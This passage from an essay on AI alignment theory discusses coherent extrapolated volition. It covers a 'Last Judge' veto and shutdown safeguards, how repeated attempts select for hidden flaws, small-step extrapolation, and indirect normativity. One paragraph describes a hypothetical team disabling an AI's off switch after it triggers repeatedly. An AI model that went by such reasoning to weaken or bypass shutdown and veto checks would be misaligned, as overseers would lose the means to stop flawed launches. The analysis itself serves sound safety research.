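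It matters whether every procedure must approve or one approval is enough. Yudkowsky would let the AI try another plausible definition of "want" if the first gave no coherent answer. He would also give the programmers about three attempts, although they should rethink their whole strategy as soon as the first fails. He was much more reluctant to allow sixteen. According to Arbital, many attempts would be alarming because the first to pass is likely to be the first whose remaining flaws are all hidden.

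Suppose 10% of attempts are sound, 10% have a hidden flaw and 80% have a flaw the judge can see. The judge rejects only the last group, so the share with a hidden flaw rises from 10% of all attempts to 50% of those accepted.

| Attempts allowed | Launches a sound plan | Launches a plan with a hidden flaw | Launches nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| 3 | 24% | 24% | 51% |
| 16 | 49% | 49% | 3% |

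The judge performs equally well in every row. Anything that passes has a 50% chance of being flawed, and more attempts make it more likely that something passes.

A third possibility is for the AI to extrapolate people in small steps, only as far as they would readily agree with, so that real people could check the result, as Fred can by opening box B and seeing the diamond. But short steps correct only shallow errors. Someone in 1800 who would have needed decades of argument to reject slavery would still support it after a short extrapolation. Cederborg adds that no distance is objectively correct. Mistaken assumptions do more damage in a long extrapolation, but it may also take a long extrapolation to reach the insight that would expose them.

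Extrapolating a person in small steps does not avoid the difficulty, because the first version may be horrified by the last even if every version endorses the next. If each step has a 1% chance of going wrong in a way that the next version accepts, a chain of 100 steps has a 63% chance of including at least one such error.

Finally, the AI could stop when the results scatter. Yudkowsky insists that it must not guess when spread and muddle are high, but should leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down in a controlled way. He expects this to catch some fundamental mistakes too. If a machine can't predict something about human moral judgement, for example, the extrapolation should fail early and harmlessly. This is a good safeguard against errors that push people in different directions, but not against an error that pushes them all the same way, because that reduces the scatter.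 The engineers who relied on one faulty table gave similar estimates that were all far from the truth, and the identical potted plants would not scatter at all.

### Whether the past should have a veto

A Last Judge can also make the opposite mistake and reject a good future. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Abolitionists would have been glad that slavery was gone, but most would have recoiled from marriages between black and white people, and some might have wondered whether abolition was a mistake if it led there. He thinks any good future will inevitably contain something that horrifies people today, because their descendants' morality will have improved. A judge who returned a 0 because of that horror would block the improvement.

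The objection is serious, but how much it matters depends on what happens after a refusal. Yudkowsky says that switching the AI off before its launch leaves humanity no worse off than before. If so, a mistaken veto only causes a delay, whereas the harm from a mistaken approval may be permanent. Suppose again that 10% of plans are bad and that the judge independently stops nine in ten of those, but is so easily shocked that it also blocks half of the sound plans. For every 100 plans, the judge prevents nine bad launches and blocks 45 good ones. The veto is worth having if a bad launch is more than five times as harmful as a false block. If half of the fatal mistakes disable the judge, a bad launch must be more than about ten times as harmful.

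For a delay of a few years, a catastrophe would easily exceed either figure. But the comparison changes if there is no second chance. Cederborg describes a team that disables the off switch after it has triggered several times, because a rival is about to launch something worse and the team suspects a malfunction. A judge who is too easily shocked makes that suspicion more plausible. The case for a present-day veto is therefore strongest when the judge uses it for gross failures, such as everyone being dead or replaced, and lets strange customs pass. This is hard to enforce because the judge gives only a single bit, so nobody learns the reason for a veto.

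### What would count as an error

Whether a trait that all extrapolated people share is a flaw depends on what makes a moral judgement right. On one view, a judgement is right simply because people would settle on it after suitable improvement, so their present judgements can still be wrong. In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, Yudkowsky explains that he understands a person's morality as what their values unfold into, rather than a list of the opinions they now hold. The values are like a short computer program with an enormous output, and the person can be mistaken about that output.

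On this view, a human trait that survives every improvement is not an error. If all properly extrapolated people cared more about relatives than strangers, no further standard would make them wrong. A faulty extrapolation procedure would still be an error, because its result would differ from what people would settle on.

It is hard to say which improvements are suitable. Giving people all the facts is not enough, since the order in which they learn them may change the views they end up with. Suppose a novel contains no false statements but reliably turns its readers into egoists. Reading it might educate them or corrupt them. They may be divided about which before they read it, and afterward they would judge the question as egoists. Almost any process can produce people who, like Dave, approve of it. When several reasonable procedures give different answers, there may be no fact about which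 one is wrong. We could still call a procedure faulty if its answer differs from those of all the reasonable ones, as it would if it led Fred to wish for a solar system full of paperclips.

The other view is that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone would conclude. On this view, both kinds of flaw can be errors. Even if billions of people were perfectly extrapolated and agreed completely, they could be mistaken, for the same reason that a competent jury can convict an innocent person on misleading evidence. Their agreement would be evidence of what is right only if learning and reflection tend to lead humans towards what is right.

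A questioner in Yudkowsky's paper raises this problem by asking about rights that no majority should be able to remove. Yudkowsky answers that the AI would have to learn about such rights from people, because they aren't recorded anywhere else. That may be true of how an AI could learn about a right, but it doesn't settle whether the right depends on people's agreement. He expected humanity to adopt a bill of rights but declined to write one into the first procedure, because he thought he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong.

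A more precise definition makes some errors easier to identify. Bostrom uses the term indirect normativity for giving an AI a method of finding its goal instead of the goal itself. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) specifies such a method exactly. It places a detailed computer model of a person's brain in a hypothetical environment with vast computing resources, and defines the AI's values as whatever the person eventually decides on. The AI does not need to run this process, because it can reason about the likely result. Christiano did not consider this an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, but to his knowledge it was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences.

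Under a definition like that, an AI that predicts the wrong result has made a plain mistake, but the definition itself may be the wrong one to use, and nothing in it would show that. It also starts from one person, who has to be capable enough to see what matters, and any copies that person makes to share the work will have the same blind spots. A later version replaces the hypothetical people with real humans and uses what they conclude while the AI protects them from interference. This removes the errors of extrapolation, but people can still make ordinary mistakes when they deliberate.

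Whichever view is right, there are no solved cases of what humanity would want if it were wiser, whereas the chemical company can plant faults in its proposals and see later which pipes leak. The nearest substitute is to predict how real people change their minds when they learn something, which tests only short extrapolations. A bolder test would give the procedure a description of people in 1800 and check whether it predicted the rejection of slavery. But people also change their minds for bad reasons, so the testers would have to use their own values to decide which changes were improvements. If the testers, the programmers and the extrapolated people all shared a mistaken assumption, that assumption would pass the test.
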